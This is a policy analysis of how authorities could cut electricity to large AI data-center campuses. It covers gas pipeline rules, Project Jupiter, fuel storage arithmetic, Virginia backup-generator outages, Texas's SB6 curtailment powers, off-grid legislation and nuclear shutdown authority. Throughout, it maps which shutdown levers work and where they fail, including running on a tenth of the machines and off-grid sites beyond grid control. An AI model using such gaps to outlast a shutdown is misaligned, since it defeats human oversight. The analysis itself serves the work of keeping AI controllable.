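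The commission can change this ranking quickly. In February 2021, just before a winter storm froze gas wells and power stations across Texas, it held an emergency meeting and moved power plants up to second place the same day. It later made the change permanent. The change was meant to maintain the public's electricity supply, so Frontier's place in the ranking is debatable. VoltaGrid could argue that it runs a power plant. Other customers could reply that the plant doesn't heat any homes and that the campus is really a large industrial user.

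But the ranking applies only when gas is scarce, so the commission could not use it to single out one campus on a mild day with full pipelines.

Safety regulators can shut down a pipeline at any time of year. The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration can order a company to close a hazardous interstate line or lower its pressure. It normally offers a hearing first, but it can act before the hearing if waiting would probably cause serious harm. The Railroad Commission enforces safety rules on most lines that stay within Texas. In both cases the hazard has to come from the pipeline. An official who wanted to cut off the gas because they believed an AI system at the campus was dangerous would need another legal basis, or a supplier that agreed to stop deliveries voluntarily.

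So the gas could stop within hours, whereas the lawsuit over xAI's turbines has gone on for months without a decision on whether to stop them. But there is currently no lawful reason to close the valve. Closing a branch line that serves only the campus would affect nobody else, but officials would hesitate much longer before ordering the company to close a main line, because that could also cut off homes and public power stations.

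### Project Jupiter: stopping a plant before it runs

In New Mexico, a campus has already been delayed because its developers had to ask permission to build the gas pipeline. Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County near the Texas border, is another Stargate site, with 1,300 MW of computing planned for Oracle and OpenAI and 2,450 MW of on-site generation.

In January 2026 Transwestern, a pipeline company owned by Energy Transfer, asked FERC for authority to build the Green Chile pipeline to the site. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a 24-inch pipe about 17.8 miles long. It would cost $60 million and carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, roughly 400 million cubic feet, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). That much gas would fuel 2 GW of piston engines.

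Most of the route crosses federal and private land, but one parcel belongs to the state. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the crossing in March. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* announced approval to cross 16 miles of public land after a 14-day environmental review. Energy Transfer asked Garcia Richard to reconsider, and in July she refused again. According to News From The States, she reasoned that the project would "undoubtedly" benefit Jupiter's investors, developers and tenants, but did not appear to do much for state lands.

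Her refusal may only delay the pipeline. In *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company with a federal certificate for an interstate pipeline can take state-owned land for the route. Transwestern's contract called for gas by August 15, 2026. The day before that deadline, the company told FERC the new date was February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues doubt it will meet that date, because FERC approved none of 33 comparable projects before the public comment period closed. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

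The air permit has also taken longer than the developers planned. In November 2025 they applied to build two gas turbine plants, each with emissions just under the federal threshold for a major source. The state received about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide.

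That led to a fight over when to hold the hearing on the new application. The hearing officer first chose mid-October. The developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, objected that this would leave the state too little time to decide by its November 23 deadline, and the officer moved the hearing up, News From The States reports. Opponents went to the New Mexico Supreme Court.

On August 23 the court paused the permit proceeding, and on September 1 it refused the developers' request to resume part of it (Bowling, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). On September 17, after 25 days, the justices unanimously lifted the pause (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). They also rejected the opponents' underlying claims (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026).

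By then the schedule was very tight. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the schedule unrealistic and reported that neither the state environment department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about it. In early November the department and the developers jointly asked for a later hearing. This was the developers' first request for a delay, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), and the finished buildings still had no power. The department is not known to have ruled on the permit by November 23.

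At Thomas's estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt per year, developers forgo $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for each month that 1,300 MW of computing sits idle. Garcia Richard only had to withhold her approval, and the developers bore the cost of waiting. Once a plant is running, as at Southaven, delay benefits the company instead. If Jupiter gets its pipeline and its permit, New Mexico officials will have far less leverage over it than they have now.

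### Private pipelines, second feeds and stored fuel

Developers in Texas can avoid some of Jupiter's trouble by building their own pipelines. Holbrook and colleagues report that a pipeline within the state needs approval mainly from the Railroad Commission, though federal rules on water crossings still apply. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, filed on its own to build a 16-inch line to a power plant there. The developer of a campus at Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipe. But the developer of a purely private line has no right to take land, so one unwilling landowner can force a new route.

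A private line gives its owner control of only the last stretch of pipe. If the line joins another company's network, that company can still close the valve at the junction. The dependence would disappear only if one company owned the wells, the pipe and the power plant. Some projects are moving in that direction. Chevron, a major gas producer, plans a plant in Texas for Microsoft, and producers in Pennsylvania increasingly want to sell gas directly to nearby data centers. If one company did own the whole supply, an outsider who wanted to cut the power would have to persuade or compel the company that profits from the electricity.

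A second pipeline gives a campus more protection, provided that each line can carry the full load. If two companies own the lines, both have to stop deliveries to cut off the gas, but a company that owns both can do it alone. Underground storage that belongs to the supplier helps when wells freeze, but not when the supplier itself stops the gas. A campus also cannot add a second line quickly. In Louisiana, an Energy Transfer subsidiary expects to need 19 months from its federal filing to open 13.2 miles of large pipe for the power stations that will supply a Meta campus.

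Fuel stored on site is available immediately, but a gigawatt of generation uses it up quickly. Cooling natural gas to a liquid shrinks it to about 1/600 of its volume, so a gallon of liquefied natural gas (LNG) yields about 80 cubic feet of gas.

| Fuel supply | Gas it holds | How long it runs 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One LNG truck, 10,000 gallons | 0.8 million cubic feet | 6 minutes |
| Factory-built LNG tank, 100,000 gallons | 8 million cubic feet | 1 hour |
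| 20 miles of 24-inch pipe at 800 pounds per square inch | About 20 million cubic feet | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Large utility LNG tank, 12.5 million gallons | 1 billion cubic feet | 5 days |

To replace a pipeline, a one-gigawatt campus would need 250 LNG trucks a day, or one every six minutes. Frontier's computers alone would need 350 a day. A truck of compressed gas carries less than half as much as an LNG truck, so compressed gas suits a plant's first few engines better than a finished campus. Only the largest kind of storage tank would keep a one-gigawatt campus running for days, and gas utilities build those tanks to supply whole cities during cold spells.

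But the operators could make each supply last ten times as long by shutting down 90% of the computing. The factory-built tank would last ten hours and the utility tank 50 days, while 25 trucks a day could supply the remaining 100 MW indefinitely. By Epoch AI's estimates, 100 MW at Frontier would power the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor that analysts use as a standard unit of AI computing. Cutting off the gas would therefore quickly reduce the computing at a well-stocked campus, but an AI system that could run on a tenth of the machines might keep going for weeks.

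## Three Virginia outages: how long data centers ran after losing power

A utility or gas supplier may be able to cut off a data center's main supply, but most data centers keep diesel generators and fuel on site. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and three outages there give some idea of how long this backup power can run.

| | July 10, 2024 | June and July 2025 | July 16–17, 2026 |
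|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fault on a transmission line | Fire at a substation | Failure of an off-grid site's gas turbines |
| Load affected | About 1,500 MW at 60 to 70 data centers | Total unknown; one Microsoft site ran 62 generators | One site, probably about 90 MW |
| What took over | Batteries and flywheels, then generators | Mostly diesel generators | Diesel generators |
| Time on backup | Hours | Several days, and a week at the Microsoft site | Almost 24 hours |
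| Did computing stop? | No stoppage reported | No stoppage reported | No stoppage reported |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. Data center companies seldom disclose small failures, so some servers may have gone down without the public hearing about it.

### July 2024: six dips in voltage

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* describes what happened next. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the continent's power grid.

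Circuit breakers at both ends of the line opened to isolate the fault, then automatically closed again because many faults clear by themselves within moments. This one hadn't, so each attempt to restore the line caused another fault. Over 82 seconds, the voltage in the area dipped six times, to between 25% and 40% of normal. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second.

In response, data centers moved about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid to backup power. *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* (Data Center Dynamics) puts the number of data centers at 60, while *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts it at about 70. Their own protective equipment disconnected them, not the utility.

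When the voltage dips, backup batteries instantly take over powering the servers, and if the grid recovers, the servers return to grid power almost immediately. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. These systems start a diesel engine at the first dip, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

Some data centers also had controls that counted the dips. Typically, three dips within a minute triggered a transfer to backup power, and only staff could switch the load back to the grid. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid. The voltage had been low for a total of 0.17 seconds by then, but the load stayed off for hours.

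Generators must have supplied the power for most of those hours, since the batteries were not designed to last that long. But the dips ended within two minutes, and the data centers could have returned to the grid much sooner than they did. The time they spent on backup power therefore shows how long staff took to switch back, and is weak evidence of how long the fuel would have lasted.

In a similar event in February 2025, about 40 data centers switched about 1,500 MW to backup power when another line failed. On July 22, 2026, a line failure led data centers to switch about 3,800 MW, the most that PJM, the region's grid operator, has ever seen. The grid's voltage rose when the first group left, which caused a second group, using about 1,100 MW, to leave too. PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits.

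Anyone planning to cut grid power to a one-gigawatt campus would have to prepare for a similar disturbance to the grid and expect backup generators to start automatically, even if no one at the site chooses to resist.

Federal regulators want data centers to stop disconnecting from the grid so readily. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write the first enforceable reliability standards for data centers, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on tolerating voltage dips. Such rules might have prevented most of the 2024 transfer, but they would not stop generators from taking over after a real loss of supply.

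### Summer 2025: a week on diesel

In 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, in the middle of Data Center Alley. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) said the data centers it served used backup power for "several days" in late June and early July, The BayNet reports. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* puts the duration at four or five days.

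A Microsoft data center in Leesburg, also in Loudoun County, ran on diesel for longer. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich, summarizing a DEQ enforcement order, writes that the substation feeding it failed in June 2025 and left it without grid power for a week. Microsoft ran 62 diesel generators throughout. The month and county match those of the fire, so this was very likely the same outage.

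Microsoft exceeded the site's permit limits on annual diesel use and on emissions. DEQ issued a notice of violation in August 2025, after the generators had stopped, and the two sides argued for months about how to measure the emissions. In September 2026, more than a year after the generators stopped, the state fined Microsoft nearly $2.5 million, its largest civil penalty against a data center, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026). That comes to about $350,000 for each day on diesel. As with xAI's turbines, the regulator could use the permit to punish the company afterward, but the permit did not stop the generators from running.

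Runs this long are unusual. A study by the Virginia legislature's research staff found that most data center operators had zero to two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. So there is little experience of how well large numbers of generators keep working over a week or more.

### July 2026: an off-grid site loses its turbines

The small off-grid data center whose turbine failure Axios reported in July 2026 was almost certainly VA2 in Sterling, Virginia, owned by Vantage, the company developing Stargate Frontier. Axios did not name the site, but Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that VA2's backup generators ran for almost 24 hours on July 16 and 17. SEJ's *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* (2026) quotes a POLITICO investigation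 that mentions only one data center in Virginia powering itself. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists VA2 as fully off-grid.

VA2 has eight gas turbines of 16.5 MW each, or 132 MW in total, for up to 96 MW of computing. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) gives the turbines' combined running time in 2025 as about 47,800 hours. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 5.5 turbines running at once, so the site's average load was at most about 90 MW.

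The site normally has two or three turbines to spare, but the failure in July was too big for the spares to cover. Vantage attributed it only to a "power failure," and the cause is not public. The diesel generators had enough capacity to replace the turbines. VA2 has 40 emergency generators that can together produce 110 MW, plus nine older ones and two for restarting the turbines.

A neighbor who said the fumes hurt his lungs complained to Michael Rolband, DEQ's director. Rolband replied that "DEQ has no regulatory authority to stop these actions," because the site was responding to an emergency that had knocked out its main power source. A county supervisor then said he would ask county staff to look for ways to regulate backup generators.

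Rolband's answer also matters for a deliberate cutoff. Virginia lets data centers run these generators after a "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" event beyond their control. In September 2025, DEQ proposed guidance under which a planned utility outage could also qualify, such as one with 14 days' notice or less. If an official abruptly ordered a site's gas or grid supply cut off, its owner could argue that the same rule allowed the site to switch to diesel. The owner might well be right unless the order also covered the generators.

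The state also might not know which generators were running. During a winter storm, DEQ said that data centers did not have to tell the agency when they used their generators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. DEQ has issued permits for 5,447 data center generators in Loudoun County alone, with a combined capacity of more than 13.6 GW.

All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026) reports that the utility, Dominion Energy, agreed this fall to supply VA2 from the grid in about two years, roughly 12 years earlier than planned. Vantage would then dismantle the turbines, and Dominion could cut off the site's main supply. But if Vantage keeps the diesel generators, they could take over as they did in July.

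### How long diesel lasts

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns a little over a third of it into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. A load of one megawatt therefore uses:

1,000 kilowatts × 24 hours ÷ 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon ≈ 1,700 gallons a day

At that rate, a 100 MW site needs about 170,000 gallons a day, or 23 truckloads of 7,500 gallons each. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 230 truckloads, nearly as many as it would need to run on liquefied natural gas.

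A widely used industry standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one or two days at full load. VA2 would have burned up to 150,000 gallons during its outage, all of which could have come from on-site tanks.

Microsoft ran on diesel for a week and very probably had trucks delivering fuel throughout the outage. The average data center generator in Loudoun County can produce about 2.5 MW, so 62 of them could produce about 155 MW. At half power, they would have burned about 930,000 gallons in seven days, or 124 truckloads. Even enough fuel for two days at full power would have lasted only four days at half power.

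Getting fuel should be even easier if only one site has lost power. In a regional blackout, hospitals and water plants also need diesel, and some fuel depots may have no electricity to run their pumps. If officials cut power to only one campus, every distributor in the area could still deliver, and diesel, unlike pipeline gas, can come from many companies. To keep the site off, officials would have to stop all of those deliveries or order the data center's operator not to run the generators. Ordering the operator is simpler, but it works only if the operator obeys.

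During the Virginia outages, Dominion wanted to restore service, DEQ let the generators run, and fuel trucks could come and go. The outages are good evidence that a data center with enough generators can run for a day, and probably a week, after losing its main supply, but not that it could outlast a cutoff that also stopped fuel deliveries. Without deliveries, a site at full load with typical fuel stocks would run out in a day or two. As with stored gas, shutting down 90% of the load would stretch this to 10 to 20 days, provided the operators could get the fuel to the generators that were still running.

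Many of the newest AI campuses would shut down much sooner after losing power because they have much less backup power for their size. A one-gigawatt campus would need more than 360 generators like VA2's to carry its full load. Stargate Frontier's diesel engines could power only a small fraction of its computing, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has none. Axios reported that the Stargate campus in Abilene has gone offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

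## Texas's disconnection law and the sites it does not reach

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which balances supply and demand on the grid that serves most of the state, can now order data centers to switch to their own generators, as data centers in Virginia did without an order. ERCOT's authority comes from Senate Bill 6, which took effect when Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, 2025. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules and approves some projects individually.

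Texas's law allows data centers to be disconnected from the grid, but a data center with enough generators can comply and keep computing. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call this disconnection power a "kill switch," which is misleading if the aim is to stop an AI system.

### What ERCOT can order

The main rules in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* apply to customers who want a new or larger grid connection at a site with more than 75 MW of total demand. The commission may lower that threshold but not raise it.

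When power runs short and ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available on the market, it may direct the utility to make a customer "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load." The wording seems to leave the choice to the customer. This authority covers sites whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand and cannot send electricity to the grid.

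If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT tells utilities to cut off customers who normally have a guaranteed supply, which engineers call firm load shed and households know as rotating outages. Utilities must now prepare to include in these cuts any customer that connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, apart from certain critical industrial and gas facilities. The utility needs a plan for cutting the customer's load and must have the necessary equipment in place before connecting the customer. The law does not specify the equipment or mention remote control, though utilities can open many high-voltage breakers from a control room. The utility should coordinate with the customer where feasible but does not need its consent.

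Senate Bill 6 also creates a voluntary program in which large customers compete to sell demand reductions to ERCOT, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The commission adopted its standards for connecting large loads on September 18, 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and gave developers more time to meet startup deadlines.

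### Leaving the grid without stopping the computers

Suppose a data center draws 100 MW from the grid and has enough generators to replace all of it. If ERCOT orders the site to use them, demand on the grid falls by 100 MW, just as it would if the staff shut down every server. The site also ends up on its generators in a firm load shed, when the utility opens its switch and batteries supply power until the generators start.

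If the site has generators for only 40 MW, the backup order does not cover it, because that is less than half of its demand. But the utility can still cut it off during firm load shed, and the site then has to drop at least 60 MW. A site with no backup would lose all its power almost at once. The law therefore stops the most computing where operators have installed the least backup, and AI training campuses increasingly have little.

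Air permits could also force a site to reduce its computing. Senate Bill 6 does not exempt anyone from emission limits, so a data center that had used up its generators' permitted hours would have to cut its load instead. Microsoft's week on diesel in Virginia suggests that some operators would exceed the limit and pay the fine later.

### Freestone and the 30-minute condition

Legislators also worried about data centers that move in beside an existing power plant. The plant stays open, but the grid loses whatever power the data center takes. Section 39.169 of the Utilities Code, added by Senate Bill 6, requires review of most such deals. It applies when a new large load would share a meter with a plant that ERCOT had registered as a stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025. The industry calls this arrangement "net metering" because the meter records only the difference between what the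 plant produces and what the data center uses.

ERCOT has 120 days to study the deal once it has all the information it needs. The commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions. If it misses that deadline, the deal counts as approved. If the plant could raise its output on demand before the deal, the conditions must require it to make at least the same capacity available to ERCOT ahead of an expected emergency.

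In May 2026 the commission approved a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* names the companies as Calpine, which would supply the power, and the data center developer CyrusOne. With both running at full capacity, the grid gets what is left:

1,099 MW − 760 MW = 339 MW

ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) describes how the operator would get the other 760 MW back. ERCOT's control room first notifies both companies to be ready. If grid conditions worsen, it sends an instruction, and within 30 minutes the data center must cut its use or switch to backup while the plant sends its full output to the grid. The control room sends a third message when they can return to normal. ERCOT's rule of thumb is that one megawatt serves about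 250 homes at peak hours, so the recovered power would supply about 190,000 homes.

Under the condition, the data center loses the plant's electricity but can use another source. To keep all its computers running, CyrusOne would need 760 MW of backup. Diesel generators would burn about 1.3 million gallons a day to supply that, or 172 truckloads. The rotating outages of February 2021 lasted almost three days. Running at full load for that long would take around 500 truckloads, at a time when many others would also need diesel. A site this big would therefore probably have to shut down much of its computing in a long emergency, though it might not have to shut down any in a shortage of a few hours.

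### Two data centers behind one wind farm

A case in Armstrong County tested how much load ERCOT can order off. In April 2026 the commission let the developer Crusoe connect a 265 MW data center behind the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm, with the same 30-minute condition. In January, Crusoe and the wind farm's owner had applied to add a 260 MW data center for Google behind the same connection. They argued that letting ERCOT order both data centers off, about 525 MW in all, would count the wind farm twice, because the grid had given up only 265.5 MW of generation.

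ERCOT replied that developers could use this reasoning to pair a huge data center with a very small generator and protect most of the load from curtailment. The commission sided with ERCOT in July (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, 2026). If only the first data center switched off, the second would use the wind farm's output, and the grid would gain no power.

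The commission also rejected Crusoe's argument that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss. It held that developers accept this risk in exchange for a faster connection. The second data center must disconnect completely from the grid when ERCOT orders it to, and Construction Dive reports that this can mean opening a physical breaker. ERCOT must give an hour's warning "when practicable." The conditions also bind any later owner.

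This is a strong legal power, but it covers only the grid connection. The same site also has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. ERCOT could order both data centers behind the wind farm to disconnect from the grid while the turbines kept supplying the rest of the campus.

### Where ERCOT's reach ends

ERCOT's orders have different effects under each of the four connection arrangements. The table assumes a new Texas data center above 75 MW.

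| Arrangement | What ERCOT or the utility can do in a shortage | What happens to the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Order a switch to backup, or cut the grid supply | They run until the backup fuel is gone, or stop if there is no backup |
| Grid-parallel | Cut the grid supply | The site loses only what its own plant cannot replace |
| Export-only, beside a plant that already served the grid | Require the plant's full output within 30 minutes | They switch to backup or stop |
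| Export-only, beside a new plant | Call on the plant's surplus, or disconnect the plant from the grid | They keep running if the plant can island |
| Off-grid | Nothing | They keep running |

Grid-parallel sites often fall outside the backup order because the law does not count a plant as backup if it can export power. A utility can still cut these sites' imports during firm load shed. Section 39.169 can also apply if the local plant is an older plant that used to serve the grid.

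A developer can avoid section 39.169 by building a new plant. The section also exempts a plant whose registration included a data center from the start, and one whose majority owner at the beginning of 2025 was the data center's parent company. According to Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT the structural advantage for data center power*, a company that owns both the plant and the data center can set up a private network by notifying ERCOT and proving common ownership, without a certificate from the commission.

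The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that off-grid sites generally don't go through ERCOT's connection process, though they may have to register with the commission. Stargate Frontier, with nearly twice Freestone's load, will be off-grid if it opens as planned.

Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT intervene only to prevent or manage a shortage of electricity. When power is plentiful, ERCOT could not use the law to disconnect a data center over officials' fears about what its AI was doing. Texas utilities may also disconnect customers who don't pay, or cut service without notice where there is a known dangerous condition. The dangerous-condition rule is meant for hazards such as faulty wiring, and its use against a dangerous AI system is untested. Federal emergency powers over electricity are separate from these state rules.

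### Does the law push data centers off the grid?

White & Case suggests that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build long-lasting storage or "fully islanded microgrids." If so, the law would reduce the number of data centers ERCOT can control, even though it was meant to give ERCOT more control over them.

The cost of the shutdowns seems too small to have that effect alone. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an islanded gigawatt costs $5 billion, and Thomas's figure for the site's revenue is $10 billion to $12 billion a year. At those figures, ERCOT would have to keep the site idle for 3,650 to 4,380 hours before the lost revenue equaled the cost of the plant. A repeat of the 2021 outages, at about 70 hours, would cost the site $80 million to $96 million. Damage to servers would add to this, but probably not enough to match the cost of the plant.

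Even a short delay in connecting to the grid costs developers more than a long emergency would. On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in ERCOT's queue, and ERCOT postponed the next step of its first large batch study until the audit was finished. DiGangi puts the queue at 474 GW. At Thomas's rate, each month of delay costs a one-gigawatt project $830 million to $1 billion in revenue. The wait for the grid therefore explains the growth of on-site gas in Texas better than fear of curtailment does.

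### State laws and the DATA Act

Some lawmakers want to make it easier for data centers to leave the grid. In many states, a company that sells electricity to a neighbor can become a regulated utility, even if its wires never connect to the public network. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that exempts off-grid suppliers from most utility regulation. That same year, Utah passed a law that lets customers of 100 MW or more buy from private plants on closed systems. In January 2026 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, published one that would exempt companies whose facilities stay off the grid.

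Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed a similar federal law that month. His Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives (DATA) Act would exempt a "consumer-regulated electric utility" from federal regulation as long as it did not connect to the grid. Reason's *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (2026) reports the case for the bill. Cotton said such a utility would serve nearby data centers without taking electricity away from families and businesses in his state. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said developers could skip connection studies that now take four to six years in some areas, and argued that if demand for AI collapsed, private investors would bear the cost of unneeded power plants instead of other customers.

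The bill's exemption from federal regulation would not affect ERCOT, which already has no way to order an off-grid site to stop. But it might weaken federal emergency powers over these plants, depending on the final wording and how courts read it.

### The GRID Act

The Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on February 11, 2026, would go further and require data centers to leave the grid. According to the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act Final Text* (2026), new data centers would have to get all their energy, including backup, from sources separate from the grid, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Existing data centers would have ten years to comply. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, reports that the bill covers sites of 20 MW or more, a much lower threshold than Texas's. During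 those ten years, operators of existing sites would have to compensate other customers for any effect on their rates.

Neither the GRID Act nor the DATA Act had become law by early December 2026. The GRID Act went to the Senate energy committee, and in September its sponsors were still asking for a hearing as a milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, stalled. *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills* (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya, 2026) reports that the House had passed the milder bill, which would press states to make technology companies pay for the power infrastructure they need. Senator Martin Heinrich blocked a quick Senate vote on it the next day. No later action on the DATA Act is known.

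The argument for the GRID Act is mostly about cost. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, promised that it would prevent data centers from raising consumers' utility prices and give consumers first priority on the grid. A data center that builds its own plant spares other customers the cost of new lines and power stations, but it also stops contributing to the fixed costs of the existing grid. If it burns gas, it competes with the public power plants for fuel, and that competition could still raise electricity prices.

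An off-grid campus cannot cause sudden swings on the public grid like the one PJM had to manage in July 2026, but it also cannot help in a shortage. ERCOT can recover 760 MW from the Freestone deal within half an hour, but it would get nothing from an off-grid plant of the same size, even if some of the generators were idle. Going off-grid would probably also make the data centers less reliable. Holbrook and colleagues note that electricity systems get cheaper and more dependable as they get bigger, which is why most developers treat on-site power as a bridge to a grid connection.

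The GRID Act would make that temporary arrangement permanent. Every covered data center would move into the last row of the table, where a grid operator cannot cut the power. Because the bill also rules out the grid as backup, developers would have a reason to install more spare generators and store more fuel, which would make it harder to shut the sites down by cutting off any single supply.

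## Susquehanna and other nuclear plants: licensed operators and federal shutdown orders

Nobody can cut off a nuclear-powered campus by closing a fuel line. Large American reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so a halt in fuel deliveries might not affect one for a year or more. But the federal government has much more control over a reactor than over a gas plant. A federally licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor runs, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order the owner to shut it down immediately. Whether the data center would then lose power depends on its wiring, which has been changing at the country's best-known nuclear-powered campus.

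### Susquehanna moves toward the grid

The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania has two reactors that can together produce 2,494 MW. Its majority owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door. In March 2024 a Talen affiliate sold the campus to Amazon Web Services for $650 million (S&P Global, 2024). The campus has room for 960 MW of data centers, which would connect directly to the plant so that their electricity would not have to travel over the public grid.

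Talen, PJM (the grid operator) and PPL Electric Utilities (the local utility) already had an agreement that allowed 300 MW to flow directly from the plant to the campus. They asked FERC, which regulates interstate electricity, to raise the limit to 480 MW. Two large utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying its share of the cost.

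FERC rejected the request in November 2024 by two votes to one, holding that PJM had not shown why Susquehanna needed terms that differed from PJM's standard agreement. The 300 MW arrangement remained in place. The dispute was about who pays for the grid, and nobody asked FERC to consider whether outsiders should be able to switch off the data center.

In June 2025 Talen and Amazon gave up on expanding the direct supply and signed a much larger contract for power through the grid. POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* reports that the contract is worth $18 billion over 17 years for up to 1,920 MW, or 77% of the plant's capacity. Deliveries will reach the full amount by 2032. The contract also moves the existing 300 MW to the grid. Utility Dive reports that this change did not need FERC's approval. Converge Digest's *Amazon Expands Nuclear Power with Talen Energy* explains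 that the plant now feeds the grid, Talen sells the electricity to Amazon as a retail supplier, and PPL delivers it.

Talen planned to make the switch in spring 2026, once PPL had finished modifying its transmission lines. According to BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy Expands Nuclear Energy Relationship with Amazon*, the work would coincide with a refueling outage. On Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Mac McFarland said that Susquehanna was restarting. In November, Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) referred to the Amazon contract as a continuing source of income. The campus has probably stopped drawing power directly from the plant, but Talen is not known to have announced that the rewiring is complete.

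If the campus now gets its power through the grid, PPL can disconnect it like any other large customer, on the grounds its service rules allow. Under the direct arrangement, the supply ran through the power plant's equipment. Talen and Amazon made the change for commercial reasons, but it has also made it easier for an outsider to cut the main supply. Other technology companies have arranged to buy nuclear power through the grid. Microsoft has a contract for the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is preparing to restart, and Meta has one for a reactor in Clinton, Illinois.

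### Who has to be in the control room

The NRC issues two kinds of license to the people who run reactors, under federal regulations (10 CFR Part 55). An operator may work the reactor's controls, and a senior operator may also direct other licensed operators. Candidates take written and practical examinations on the plant where they will work. Once licensed, they need regular retraining and a medical examination every two years.

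Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54 also attaches conditions to every nuclear plant's license. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls at all times while the plant is operating. Paragraph (m) also requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running.

The same paragraph sets the minimum number of licensed people on each shift. For a plant with two reactors, like Susquehanna, it depends on how many are running and whether they share a control room:

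| Reactors running | One control room | Two control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 senior operators and 3 operators | 3 senior operators and 4 operators |
| One | 2 senior operators and 3 operators | 2 senior operators and 3 operators |
| Neither | 1 senior operator and 2 operators | 1 senior operator and 2 operators |

A two-reactor plant at full power needs at least five licensed operators on site, or seven if it has two control rooms, plus mechanics, radiation specialists and armed guards. Even when both reactors are shut down and cold, three licensed operators must stay.

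These numbers go back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which operators misinterpreted their instruments and part of the reactor core melted. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* explains that the agency adopted the staffing rule in July 1983 so that every plant would have enough licensed people for both normal work and emergencies. The rule was meant to protect the public from the reactor, but it also means that someone with the training and authority to shut the reactor down is always on site.

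### Who may shut a reactor down

The operators can stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds by inserting the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. Plant procedures authorize them to do this without asking a manager first if they think the reactor is in danger. An automatic protection system does the same if pressure, water level or another measurement passes a set limit.

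The owner can have the reactor shut down for any reason, including a commercial one. The owner must do so if important safety equipment stays out of service longer than the plant's license allows.

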